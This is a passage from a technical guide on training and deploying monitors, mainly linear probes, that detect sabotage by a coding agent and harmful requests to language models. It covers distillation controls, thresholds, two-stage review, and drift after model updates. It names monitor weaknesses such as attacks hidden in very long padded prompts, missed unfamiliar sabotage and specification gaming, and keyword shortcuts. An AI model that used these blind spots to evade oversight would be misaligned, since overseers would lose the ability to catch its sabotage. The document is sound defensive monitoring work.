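| Online shopping | Clicks, additions to cart | 63.13 | 62.88 | 73.23 | −2.5% | −7% to 2% |
| Heart disease survey | Age, income and similar facts | 61.64 | 61.11 | 67.38 | −9% | −17% to −2% |
| Asteroids | Some recorded properties | 90.28 | 90.29 | 91.35 | 1% | −6% to 8% |
| Smoking and drinking | Some medical measurements | 69.05 | 69.09 | 73.08 | 1% | −3% to 4% |

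The last two columns are calculated from the published averages and their spread over ten random starts. Even at the favorable end of these ranges, no student recovered more than 8% of the gap.

However, these datasets are a poor match for a monitor with few labels. The last three contain roughly 260,000, 90,000 and 900,000 records, and 70% of each went into training. With that many labels, a calibrated teacher should in theory make no difference. The models were also two-layer networks trained on tables of numbers, and every example had a label, so the results provide little evidence about a probe with 3,500 expert verdicts and 100,000 unreviewed transcripts.

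### Two earlier successes, rerun

Provodin and colleagues also reran the experiments that had made generalized distillation look promising. One used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had trained the teacher on the full 28-by-28-pixel images and the student on versions reduced to 7 by 7. With 300 or 500 training images, the student was clearly more accurate than the baseline. But the original experiment stopped after 50 passes through the training data, and the student's lead soon disappeared when the models trained for longer. The comparison also left out the teacher's 50 passes, so a baseline with the same total computation would have had 100.

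This rerun is more relevant to monitors than the results on the four large datasets, because a teacher should help most when there are only a few hundred labels.

The other experiment used SARCOS, a set of measurements from a robot arm. The student predicts the force at each of seven joints from 21 readings, and the teacher predicts it from the forces at the other six joints. Lopez-Paz and colleagues reported that distillation reduced the student's error when the teacher had learned from 300 examples. But their code divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature. Dividing a classifier's scores makes its probabilities less extreme, but dividing a predicted force just moves it toward zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with a constant zero, the student did best of all.

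A useless teacher can help by regularizing the student. With a squared-error loss, mixing the true value y with a target of zero, weighted by λ, trains the student to predict (1 − λ)y. Shrinking predictions toward zero in this way can reduce overfitting when data is scarce. A monitor's soft labels can have the same effect, since a temperature above 1 pulls them toward 50%. The baseline therefore needs its own well-chosen regularization before anyone credits the teacher with an improvement.

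The gain in the simulation with a known distance to the boundary also disappeared, in that case once the baseline had enough data.

### TRAM and wrong labels

Privileged information can also limit the damage from wrong labels. Suppose one of the coding company's reviewers is careless and gives random verdicts. An ordinary monitor is trained to fit those verdicts using only the transcripts. If the training inputs also identify each transcript's reviewer, the model can attribute the randomness to the reviewer instead.

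Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer and Marginalize*, built a network called TRAM around this idea. Its shared layers turn x into a set of features, φ(x). One output, or "head", predicts the label from φ(x) and z, and another predicts it from φ(x) alone. Training solves two problems:

- choose φ and the first head to minimize ℓ(y, first head(φ(x), z))
- keep φ fixed and choose the second head to minimize ℓ(y, second head(φ(x)))

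In practice both run at once, but only the first head's errors change the shared layers. After training, the team removes the first head, so the deployed network takes no more computation than the baseline.

In a demonstration with 2,500 examples, the correct labels followed a sine curve and an unreliable annotator supplied 30% of the labels at random. The extra signal, z, marked the random labels. TRAM's features allowed a nearly perfect fit to the average label at each x, while an ordinary network did much worse. Provodin and colleagues found that the ordinary network caught up with more training. They then set z to zero for every example and TRAM did just as well, so its faster learning in this experiment came from the network's design.

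They also object that TRAM doesn't remove the noise, because it ends up at 0.7 times the sine curve. This objection is weaker, because Collier and colleagues were trying to fit the average label. The random labels average zero, so 0.7 times the curve is the right answer. Scaling the curve also leaves the cases in the same order, which is often all a monitor needs.

The results on real data are more convincing. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested TRAM on image collections with many more wrong labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the 2022 results in the first three rows and the 2023 results in the last four.

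| Dataset | Training labels correct | Baseline | Self-distillation | Distillation with z | TRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 79% | 67.0 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Relabelled ImageNet | 68% | 71.7 | 72.6 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| Civil Comments | – | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10H, worst labels | 35% | 55.0 | 47.9 | 45.4 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 60% | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
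| CIFAR-100N | 60% | 60.4 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet-PI, high noise | 16% | 47.7 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 53.3 |

Civil Comments contains reader comments from news sites, and its privileged information lists the identity groups that each comment mentions. In the image datasets, z describes the annotator, for example by identity or reaction time. (Other image models played the annotators for the two ImageNet datasets.)

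The distillation results are consistent with the critique. Adding z changed the student's accuracy by −2.5 to +0.8 points compared with self-distillation. On the first two datasets, TRAM did no better than self-distillation either.

TRAM beat every alternative in the table by a wide margin on CIFAR-10H with the worst labels, but it gained nothing on CIFAR-10N. The annotator data in CIFAR-10N is averaged over batches of images, so it is too coarse to identify individual mistakes. If TRAM's design alone had produced the gains on CIFAR-10H, it should have helped on CIFAR-10N too.

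Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then kept TRAM and changed only z. On CIFAR-10N, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 87.9% when z marked which labels were wrong, and to 89.3% when z also contained the wrong label itself. When z contained the recorded label of every example, accuracy fell to 48.9%. In that case the first head could predict the label from z alone, so its training did not require the shared layers to learn anything from the image. When z contains information only about the wrong labels, the shared layers can still learn from the correct ones. A real team can't build the two best versions, because doing so requires knowing the correct labels, but the results show that the content of z can greatly affect TRAM's accuracy.

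In the 2023 study, giving every example its own random vector in addition to the real z raised TRAM's accuracy on all four image datasets, including by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10N. A random vector contains no information about the image, but the first head can use it as an identification number to memorize wrong labels. Shuffling z preserves this benefit if each example's z is distinctive, but making z constant removes it, so a team testing TRAM should run both controls.

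TRAM can't help the coding company's linear probe, though, because the probe's activations are fixed. There are no shared layers to protect, so the second head would be identical to the baseline. The method would suit a small text monitor or a probe with adapters.

### Positive results that survive some controls

The search-ranking experiments by Yang and colleagues are more convincing than the MNIST results. They compared each model's best result within 100 passes through the data, and the baseline had begun to overfit before the end, so undertraining doesn't explain the student's lead. Self-distillation doesn't explain it either, as noted earlier.

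The Amazon student learned from clicks and additions to the cart, the same kinds of signal that failed in online shopping. The Amazon teachers scored many unlabelled searches, whereas every example in the shopping data had a label. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the theory that z helps most when a teacher can score unlabelled cases.

Newer results for language models are mixed. *DOPD* (2026) compares training with several kinds of privileged information to training with none. For questions about images, outlining and naming the relevant objects for the teacher improved results by 4.2 and 7.2 points. Giving the teacher the final answer made the student worse than training without privileged information. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained agents that use software tools and found that the amount of information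 in z was the best predictor of success. In some settings, though, z helped little or did harm.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, show that a large gain can be wrongly credited to privileged information. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, using a teacher that was given worked solutions. The student's average on four benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5%, but it reached 67.6% when the teacher was given the solution to a different problem. Without that control, the 24-point gain would have looked like a success for privileged information. When the teacher was in reasoning mode, students reached 59.4% if the teacher had the correct solution and 60.3% if it had none.

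### Which control runs to make

Each control below tests a different explanation for a student's lead.

| Control run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Baseline trained as long and tuned as carefully as the student | The original baseline was undertrained or badly regularized |
| Baseline with more ordinary labels, bought for the same money | The budget would have done as much good without z |
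| Self-distillation on the same transcripts | Soft labels or extra transcripts produced the gain |
| Same teacher design, with z constant | The teacher's size or design produced the gain |
| Same teacher design, with z shuffled | The student would gain from any z, even one from the wrong transcript |
| Several training sizes | The gain exists only when labels are scarce |
| Keyword classifier | Surface wording is enough to pass the test |
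| Test data from unfamiliar sources | The monitor learned the habits of its training sources |

Undertraining is easy to rule out for a linear probe. With cross-entropy and a standard penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, so the team can train until the loss stops falling. It should choose the penalty strength separately for the baseline and the student. Faster learning can still be useful when training is expensive, and *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* pursues both that and better learning. A team needs to compare models at the end of training to distinguish faster learning from a better final model.

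*Distill or Annotate?* (Kang, Xu and Ritter, 2023) compared distillation with buying labels on six language tasks. The teacher had 11 billion parameters and no privileged information, and the student had 60 million parameters. On a fact-checking task that started with 5,000 labels, another $100 bought either 775 more labels or enough computing time to train the teacher and distill it on 99,000 unlabelled examples. The extra labels gave 68.1% accuracy, and distillation gave 74.3%. Reaching about the same accuracy as distillation with labels alone cost $1,032.

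Distillation was not always the better way to spend the budget. On a task of finding named items in laboratory instructions, training the teacher used up most of a $100 budget and left enough for only 7,000 unlabelled examples. The student scored 65.3, while the model with more labels scored 68.2. The small fact-checking model also outperformed the distilled student when trained on the full set of about 105,000 labels.

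Kang and colleagues also tested self-distillation on 100,000 unlabelled examples. It did worse than the large teacher on all six tasks, so the extra examples alone did not explain the benefit.

The team should replace z with a constant or shuffle it before fitting the teacher. If it fits the teacher on real sandbox records and shuffles them only for scoring, the teacher will rely on records from the wrong transcripts and give bad scores, so almost any student would beat that control. The team should also shuffle z separately within reviewed and unreviewed transcripts, because the two groups contain different shares of sabotage.

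**Keywords and unfamiliar sources.** Both the baseline and the student should be compared with a keyword classifier and tested on data from unfamiliar sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. A probe for Llama-3.1-70B that scored 99.6% on familiar sources recognized only 13% and 17% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections.

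A keyword classifier's good performance doesn't prove that a probe relies on the same words, so Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful part of prompts while keeping the phrasing, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting harmless prompts. Rephrasing those prompts raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%, which shows how much the probes had depended on phrasing. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions containing alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a Python process.

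The coding company can run the equivalent test with harmless sessions by the same testers, using the same kind of task and wording as in their sabotage sessions. It should also keep some testers and sabotage methods out of training.

### Repeated runs and intervals

Each control needs more than one run, because the differences may be small. The runs must vary whatever could change the result, which for neural networks includes the random starting weights. A linear probe trained to its minimum reaches the same solution from any starting weights, so the team should vary the training transcripts, the cross-fitting groups and the sample of unreviewed traffic.

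The choice of test cases adds uncertainty that repeated training can't reveal. Zhang and colleagues measured it with a paired bootstrap. They drew 10,000 random samples, with replacement, from their 384 test problems and compared the two students on the same problems each time. The middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% confidence interval. A monitoring team should draw whole groups of related sessions, such as all sessions by one tester, because those sessions resemble each other.

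Testing several signals increases the chance that one looks good by luck. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the 1.30-point advantage of polished solutions had an interval that excluded zero (0.20 to 2.41), but it was not statistically significant after a Holm correction for six comparisons. The Holm method requires the smallest of the six p-values to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. When they compared students at the same training step, an apparent benefit from applying the loss to more of each response also mostly disappeared.

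### Reading the results in the running example

The coding company wants to know whether its sandbox records improve the probe. Suppose rerunning the code for 100,000 transcripts costs $20,000. The same money could instead pay for 200 more expert reviews at $100 each. The teacher is a larger model that reads both the transcript and the sandbox record.

**All the results in this table are invented.** Each column shows a different possible outcome of the same experiment. The figures are percentages of 600 bad test transcripts caught at a 1% false positive rate. The last two rows use a second set of 600 from unfamiliar testers and methods.

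| Run | Transfer | Only more labels | Undertraining | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, first attempt | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Student of the sandbox teacher | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Sandbox teacher | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Baseline, fully trained | 51 | 51 | 60 | 51 |
| Fully trained baseline with 200 more reviews | 52 | 52 | 61 | 52 |
| Self-distillation | 51 | 53 | 60 | 51 |
| Student of a teacher with constant z | 52 | 60 | 60 | 52 |
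| Student of a teacher with shuffled z | 51 | 59 | 60 | 51 |
| Keyword classifier | 31 | 31 | 31 | 57 |
| Fully trained baseline, unfamiliar sources | 41 | 41 | 49 | 20 |
| Student, unfamiliar sources | 49 | 48 | 49 | 19 |

The first three rows are the same in every column, so a team that measured only those rows would report in every case that the student had recovered 40% of the gap.

In the **transfer** column, full training adds one point to the baseline, and the larger teacher without sandbox records adds another. The other eight points require real records attached to the right transcripts. The student also keeps an eight-point lead on unfamiliar sources. Relative to the fully trained baseline, it recovers 38% of the gap, or (60 − 51) / (75 − 51).

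To calculate a confidence interval for the nine-point lead, the team counts the transcripts on which the two monitors disagree. Suppose the student alone catches 78 and the baseline alone catches 24. The difference is 54 of 600 transcripts, or 9 points, and its standard error is √(102 − 54²/600) / 600, or 1.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about 6 to 12 points. Treating the two results as coming from separate test sets would give a wider interval, from 3 to 15.

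In the **only more labels** column, a teacher with constant z produces an equally good student, so the sandbox records add nothing. The larger model's scores on unreviewed transcripts are still useful, so the company should keep the teacher and stop paying for the reruns. Self-distillation gains only two points, so extra transcripts scored by another probe would not be enough.

In the **undertraining** column, the baseline reaches 60 when it trains for long enough. The company should deploy it and drop the teacher.

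In the **shortcut** column, the controls on z look the same as they do for transfer, and the sandbox records did improve the student's score. But a keyword classifier does nearly as well, and both monitors catch only about 20% of the sabotage from unfamiliar sources. The records probably helped the student recognize the testers' habits. The company needs more varied training data before it can learn anything useful about the teacher.

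Even real transfer may not be worth its cost. In the transfer column, spending the rerun money on expert reviews instead would add only one point, so the reruns are the better use of it. If 200 more reviews had raised the baseline to 60, the sandbox records would still have worked, but the company would have had no reason to prefer them.

Repeating the experiment with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,500 verdicts shows how long the student's advantage is likely to last as the company collects more. If each doubling adds three points to the baseline's score, the baseline needs three more doublings, or 28,000 verdicts, to reach the student's current score. The company can't afford that many, so the teacher is worth keeping. If the student's lead has already disappeared at 2,000 verdicts, the company has enough verdicts to do without the teacher.

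## Thresholds, second-stage review and retraining in deployment

A probe outputs a score, and the team has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. In the running example, 1,000 of a day's million transcripts are bad. Suppose that at a given threshold the probe catches 80% of the bad transcripts and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 800 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct.

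That share is the monitor's precision, and it depends on how rare bad cases are:

odds that a flagged transcript is bad = (bad / harmless transcripts) × (catch rate / false positive rate)

Here the odds that an alarm is right are 1/999 × 80, or about 0.08. For half of the alarms to be right, the catch rate would have to be about 1,000 times the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the company would get 999 false alarms a day. If the probe still caught 80% of the bad transcripts, 44% of its alarms would be right. But a stricter threshold also makes the probe miss more bad transcripts. If the catch rate fell to 50%, 33% of its alarms would be right, and the company would miss 500 bad transcripts a day instead of 200.

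AUROC doesn't show which monitor handles this trade-off better. In a hypothetical comparison, monitor A's scores for bad and harmless transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, with means 2.5 standard deviations apart. Monitor B gives top scores to 60% of the bad transcripts and scores the other 40% no differently from harmless ones.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.80 |
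| Caught at 5% false positives | 80% | 62% |
| Caught at 1% false positives | 57% | 60% |
| Caught at 0.1% false positives | 28% | 60% |

If every alarm interrupts a user, the company should deploy B, despite its much lower AUROC. If a second-stage reviewer can check 50,000 alarms a day, A is better.

Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 harmless transcripts, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate lies near the tenth-highest score, and the resulting rate has a standard error of about a third of its value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about 100 harmless transcripts above the threshold, so a 0.1% false positive rate requires 100,000 harmless transcripts in total. The company has that many unreviewed transcripts, but about 100 of them are bad and tend to have the highest scores, so it can't treat the top 0.1% as false alarms. For a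 5% false positive rate, the few bad transcripts hardly matter, so the company can set the threshold using unreviewed transcripts.

### A second monitor for what the first one flags

Since a single cheap monitor can't be both sensitive and strict about what it flags, most production designs use two stages. The cheap student monitor scans everything, and a more expensive monitor reviews only what the student flags.

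Suppose the company uses monitor A at a 5% false positive rate. Each day it flags 800 bad and 49,950 harmless transcripts, about one in 20 of the total. For each of these, the company reruns the agent's code in a sandbox and gives a large model the results along with the transcript. The second stage therefore has the privileged information that the probe had to do without. At the 20 cents a rerun assumed earlier, this costs about $10,000 a day, compared with $200,000 for all traffic. If the second stage confirms 90% of the bad transcripts it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the company gets 720 true alarms and 500 false ones a day, so 59% of its alarms are correct.

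Even 1,220 alarms a day would use up the company's 5,000 expert reviews in about four days. The company would have to automate most of its responses, for example by pausing the session and asking the user to confirm, and have experts review only a sample of the alarms.

The second stage can't recover the 200 bad transcripts that the probe never passed on. The team should therefore compare students by how many bad transcripts each passes on, with the total passed on limited to what the second stage can review. The best student at a 1% false positive rate may not be the best at 5%, so a team planning a two-stage system should compare students at the rate it will use.

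The team also has to test the second stage on transcripts the probe has flagged. A large model that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless transcripts may wrongly flag a much larger share of the harmless ones that the probe passes on, since both can misclassify a legitimate deletion as sabotage. If that share were 5%, the second stage would produce about 2,500 false alarms a day instead of 500.

### Anthropic's production classifiers

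Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system behind the 1% overhead and 0.05% refusal rate mentioned at the beginning. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two:

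final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

During a month of real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges for a second reading. Anthropic could let it flag far more exchanges than users would have tolerated if each flag had led to a refusal.

Most of the compute savings come from replacing the first-stage language model with a probe. An earlier version used two language models, the first of which used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Each exchange therefore took, on average, 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of a second-stage reading, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average to about 0.055 and matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as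 an earlier design in which a classifier built from an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, read every exchange.

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's works because the two monitors make different mistakes. On attempts to extract dangerous information, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than a second language model's scores did, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. The probe and the Haiku classifier together beat either one alone and also beat the pair of language models. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did, which is tolerable in a first stage.

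The researchers also tried distillation, training a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on soft labels from a larger classifier. It performed about as well as a probe trained on the hard labels from their synthetic data. Using more than about a quarter of the training examples didn't help either. Both results fit the theory that a teacher makes little difference when labels are plentiful.

A loss designed for labels that cover a whole exchange did help. Two conversations can open identically even if only one later turns harmful. An ordinary loss applied to every token pushes the probe toward a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens that the probe already scored as most harmful, so the opening had little effect on the loss. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. Coding agents' transcripts pose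 the same problem, since most sabotage sessions begin with ordinary work.

### Which transcripts to pass on

McKenzie and colleagues tested a similar combination of a high-stakes probe and a language model. The combination beat either one alone across a range of budgets. Adding a 1-billion-parameter model improved the results even though that model was worse than the probe.

Their rule for choosing which conversations to send to the second stage doesn't suit rare events, though. It selects those with scores closest to the median, on the grounds that the probe is least certain about them. Half of the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell between the two classes. On the coding company's traffic, the median transcript is plainly harmless, so the rule would send ordinary sessions to the second stage. A team looking for rare events should send the highest-scoring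 transcripts instead.

The researchers also suggest using probes as first filters at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, where they catch far more than at 1%. The company's second stage would then have to review 200,000 to 400,000 harmless transcripts a day, which would eliminate much of the saving.

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini use two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues treat a prompt as harmless below the lower one and as an attack above the upper one, and send only those in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reviews them using fixed instructions. The best version sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error than Flash alone. Another setting also had a lower error than Flash, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for better accuracy. When attacks are rare, few prompts score above the upper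 threshold, so skipping the second review for them saves little, and it gives up the chance to correct the probe's highest-scoring false alarms.

### Inputs far longer than the training examples

The Gemini probes are also a clear example of monitors failing on unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained them on short prompts to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid attack requests in prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

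| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe over short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
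| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error combines results from nine tests, weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts by 50, missed attacks by 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions by 2. Kramár and colleagues used the same weights to choose each probe's threshold.

Averaging fails because the padding has far more tokens than the attack. If 100 attack tokens score +10 and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but hundreds of thousands of tokens with small weights can still outweigh a hundred important ones.

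Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this problem, but it gives longer prompts more chances for a false alarm. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate windows of ten tokens. If the windows were independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of prompts would require a false positive rate of about one in nine million per window. The number of windows probably explains why the linear probe that scored each prompt by its highest running average flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts.

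The researchers' solution was to compute an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and take the highest of those averages. An automated search with AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs, found another design that did about as well. Training on long prompts worked slightly better than either but cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations for the long training prompts don't all fit in the accelerators' memory at once.

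A coding agent's sessions also get longer as the agent improves, so the company should report catch rates and false positive rates separately for short, medium and long transcripts. An overall average could hide the fact that a probe misses nearly everything in the longest transcripts.

### Monitors that stop early

A probe can also have stages of its own. *Beyond Linear Probes* starts with an ordinary linear probe and adds terms that depend on combinations of activations:

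score = b + w·a + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·a)² + Σᵣ μᵣ(vᵣ·a)³ + …

Here a is the vector of activations, and the other symbols are learned numbers and vectors. The researchers train one term at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so the score is usable after any number of terms. In use, the monitor adds terms until its estimated probability of harm falls below a chosen limit, such as 10%, or rises above 100% minus that limit, in this case 90%, so it stops after the linear term in clear cases.

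On a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, stopping early gave nearly the accuracy of the full five-term monitor with slightly more computation than a linear probe. But the full monitor was only slightly better than the linear probe, with an F1 score on the test set 0.04 to 1.35 points higher across four models. Each extra term takes 64 times as many multiplications as the linear probe, which is still far fewer than a small language model needs.

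Because bad transcripts are rare, the stopping rule's lower limit should be well below 1%. With limits of 10% and 90%, the rule would treat a transcript with a 5% chance of being bad as clearly harmless, although that transcript is 50 times as likely to be bad as the average one. The probabilities must also be calibrated for real traffic.

### New misconduct and new users

A monitor that works at launch can get worse as the traffic changes. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a large training set helps a monitor detect new kinds of misconduct. It compared Qwen3-4B, a small language model, after training on 153,581 examples with the same model without that training.

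Training a monitor on insecure code cut its miss rate on insecure code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. Training on the full set reduced false alarms overall and improved detection of safety violations, but the miss rate on unfamiliar specification gaming rose from 49% before any training to 70%. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

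Some of this may come from a shift in the threshold. The monitors gave yes-or-no verdicts, and raising the threshold for a yes reduces false alarms and increases misses even if the monitor ranks cases as well as before. A team that uses the verdicts unchanged gets the same errors whatever the cause. Training on more examples of known misconduct did not prepare the monitor for the new kind, so the company needs a way to find sabotage that its training data doesn't cover.

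New users are easier to handle, because a few labels from their setting can help a great deal. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report in their summary of the high-stakes study that adding 32 local examples raised the probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. Adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than every language-model monitor they tried. The original synthetic training data remained useful even with 256 local examples.

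Half of those 32 examples were high-stakes, so collecting a similar set would take far more than 32 reviews. To find 16 bad transcripts by random review, the coding company would have to read about 16,000. It would need only about 320 reviews if it sampled from the 1% of transcripts that its older classifier scores highest, where one in 20 is bad, but that sample would leave out the bad transcripts that the older classifier scores low.

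### A new model under an old probe

A probe reads one model's activations, so updating that model can break the probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and left the probes unchanged while the models were updated. Quantization, which stores weights with less precision to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were affected most, and probes for refusals least.

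Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that heavier training damaged probes much less. He trained probes on four base models to recognize harmful requests, then applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the original type of prompt and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set. The two studies' results may differ because Duan averaged results over six fixed layers and used only the last token, while Tsatsos chose the best layer for each model and averaged over eight tokens.

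A probe that still ranks cases well can fail in use if its threshold no longer suits the data. Tsatsos set thresholds to catch 90% of the harmful requests in one collection, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% in another. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, and 38% to 68% after the move to the reasoning models.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model and changed nothing else. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

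In the worst case, moving from a base model to its chat version raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. That would take the coding company from about 10,000 false alarms a day to 151,000. An update can also make the monitor miss more harmful prompts, which is harder to notice because a team that tracked only complaints about false alarms would think the monitor had improved. After an update from one version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model to the next, the probe caught 37% of harmful prompts instead of 74%, while its false alarms nearly disappeared.

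This can happen while AUROC stays the same. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Adding 1.3 standard deviations to every score, bad or harmless, leaves the ranking and therefore AUROC unchanged, but puts 15% of harmless transcripts above the threshold. In Shire and Kim's data, changes in the average and spread of harmless scores accounted for most of the change in false positives.

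The repair takes little work. The team keeps a set of harmless transcripts, runs them through the new model and sets the threshold again using the new scores. In nine comparisons, this returned the false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without any new labels. If the stored transcripts don't resemble current traffic, the new threshold will be wrong for that traffic.

If the ranking has worsened too, a team can try realignment before collecting labels. It runs the same unlabelled transcripts through the old and new models and fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 of Duan's damaged probes, though the standard was lenient: a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. For a linear probe, the team can multiply the map into the weights once, so the monitor needs no extra computation when it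 runs. Realignment doesn't fix the threshold, so the team should reset it afterwards. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version of the map left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

### Labels that come only from flagged cases

A two-stage monitor produces new training data every day. The company's second stage produces a sandbox record and a verdict for each of the 50,750 transcripts that reach it, and these labeled transcripts are the same kind of example that the first probe's teacher learned from. The other 949,250 transcripts get neither a record nor a verdict, and they include the 200 bad ones that the probe missed.

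Retraining a probe on only the flagged transcripts can make it much worse. Suppose a cruder monitor flags every session in which the agent deletes files or hides output, and no session includes both. The team retrains a linear probe on the flagged sessions, with a light penalty on large weights.

| Sessions | Number | Bad | True rate | Retrained probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hides output | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
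| Agent deletes files | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 989,000 | 850 | 0.09% | 2.3% |

The new probe correctly classifies both groups it was trained on. But file deletion was the less dangerous of the two signs, so the probe learned to give sessions a lower score when the agent deletes files. As a result, it scores nearly a million ordinary sessions above those with file deletion. Testing the probe on flagged sessions would not reveal this error.

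Acting on alarms also removes evidence. If the company stops a session before the agent deletes anything, it may never learn whether the deletion would have done harm.

To correct this, the company can also send a random sample of unflagged transcripts to the second stage. Suppose it adds 5,000 a day, which raises its sandbox bill by about a tenth. In 30 days, the sample contains about 32 bad transcripts out of 150,000. At the second stage's usual threshold, these would be hard to find among some 1,500 false alarms. With a stricter threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts and catches 70% of bad ones, experts would have to read about 172 transcripts a month, of which 22 would be bad. The company could then estimate that its probe misses about 200 bad transcripts a day, give or take 40. This estimate depends on the 70% catch rate, which may be lower for sabotage that the probe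 missed, and it excludes sabotage that neither stage can detect.

In retraining, the company should weight these examples as it did the expert reviews, by the number of transcripts each one represents:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) / qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the chance that transcript i received a verdict, and N is the total number of transcripts. Flagged transcripts have q = 1 and count once, while each unflagged transcript in the random sample counts about 190 times. Weights that large make the result noisy, so the company should pool several months of samples. It could also sample more heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely, as long as it records the chances it used and gives every transcript some chance of selection.

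### A schedule of checks

Different measurements reveal different kinds of failure. The company's flag rate mostly reflects harmless traffic. If sabotage doubled, the probe would flag only 800 more transcripts on top of 50,750, a 1.6% increase that could easily be mistaken for normal daily variation. Alarms confirmed by the second stage, true and false together, would rise 59%, from 1,220 to about 1,940. The intervals and limits below are reasonable starting points for the invented service, but they have not been tested.

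| When | What to check | What calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Share of transcripts flagged, by length and customer | A change of more than a fifth from the same weekday's average |
| Every week | Number and share of flagged transcripts that the second stage confirms | A lasting change in either |
| Every month | Random sample of unflagged transcripts | More misses than sampling error can explain, or a new kind of sabotage |
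| Every three months | Planted sabotage from new testers, using new methods | A clearly lower catch rate than on familiar methods |
| Before any change to the agent's model or system prompt | Stored harmless and bad transcripts, run through the new version | A false positive rate or catch rate that has moved |
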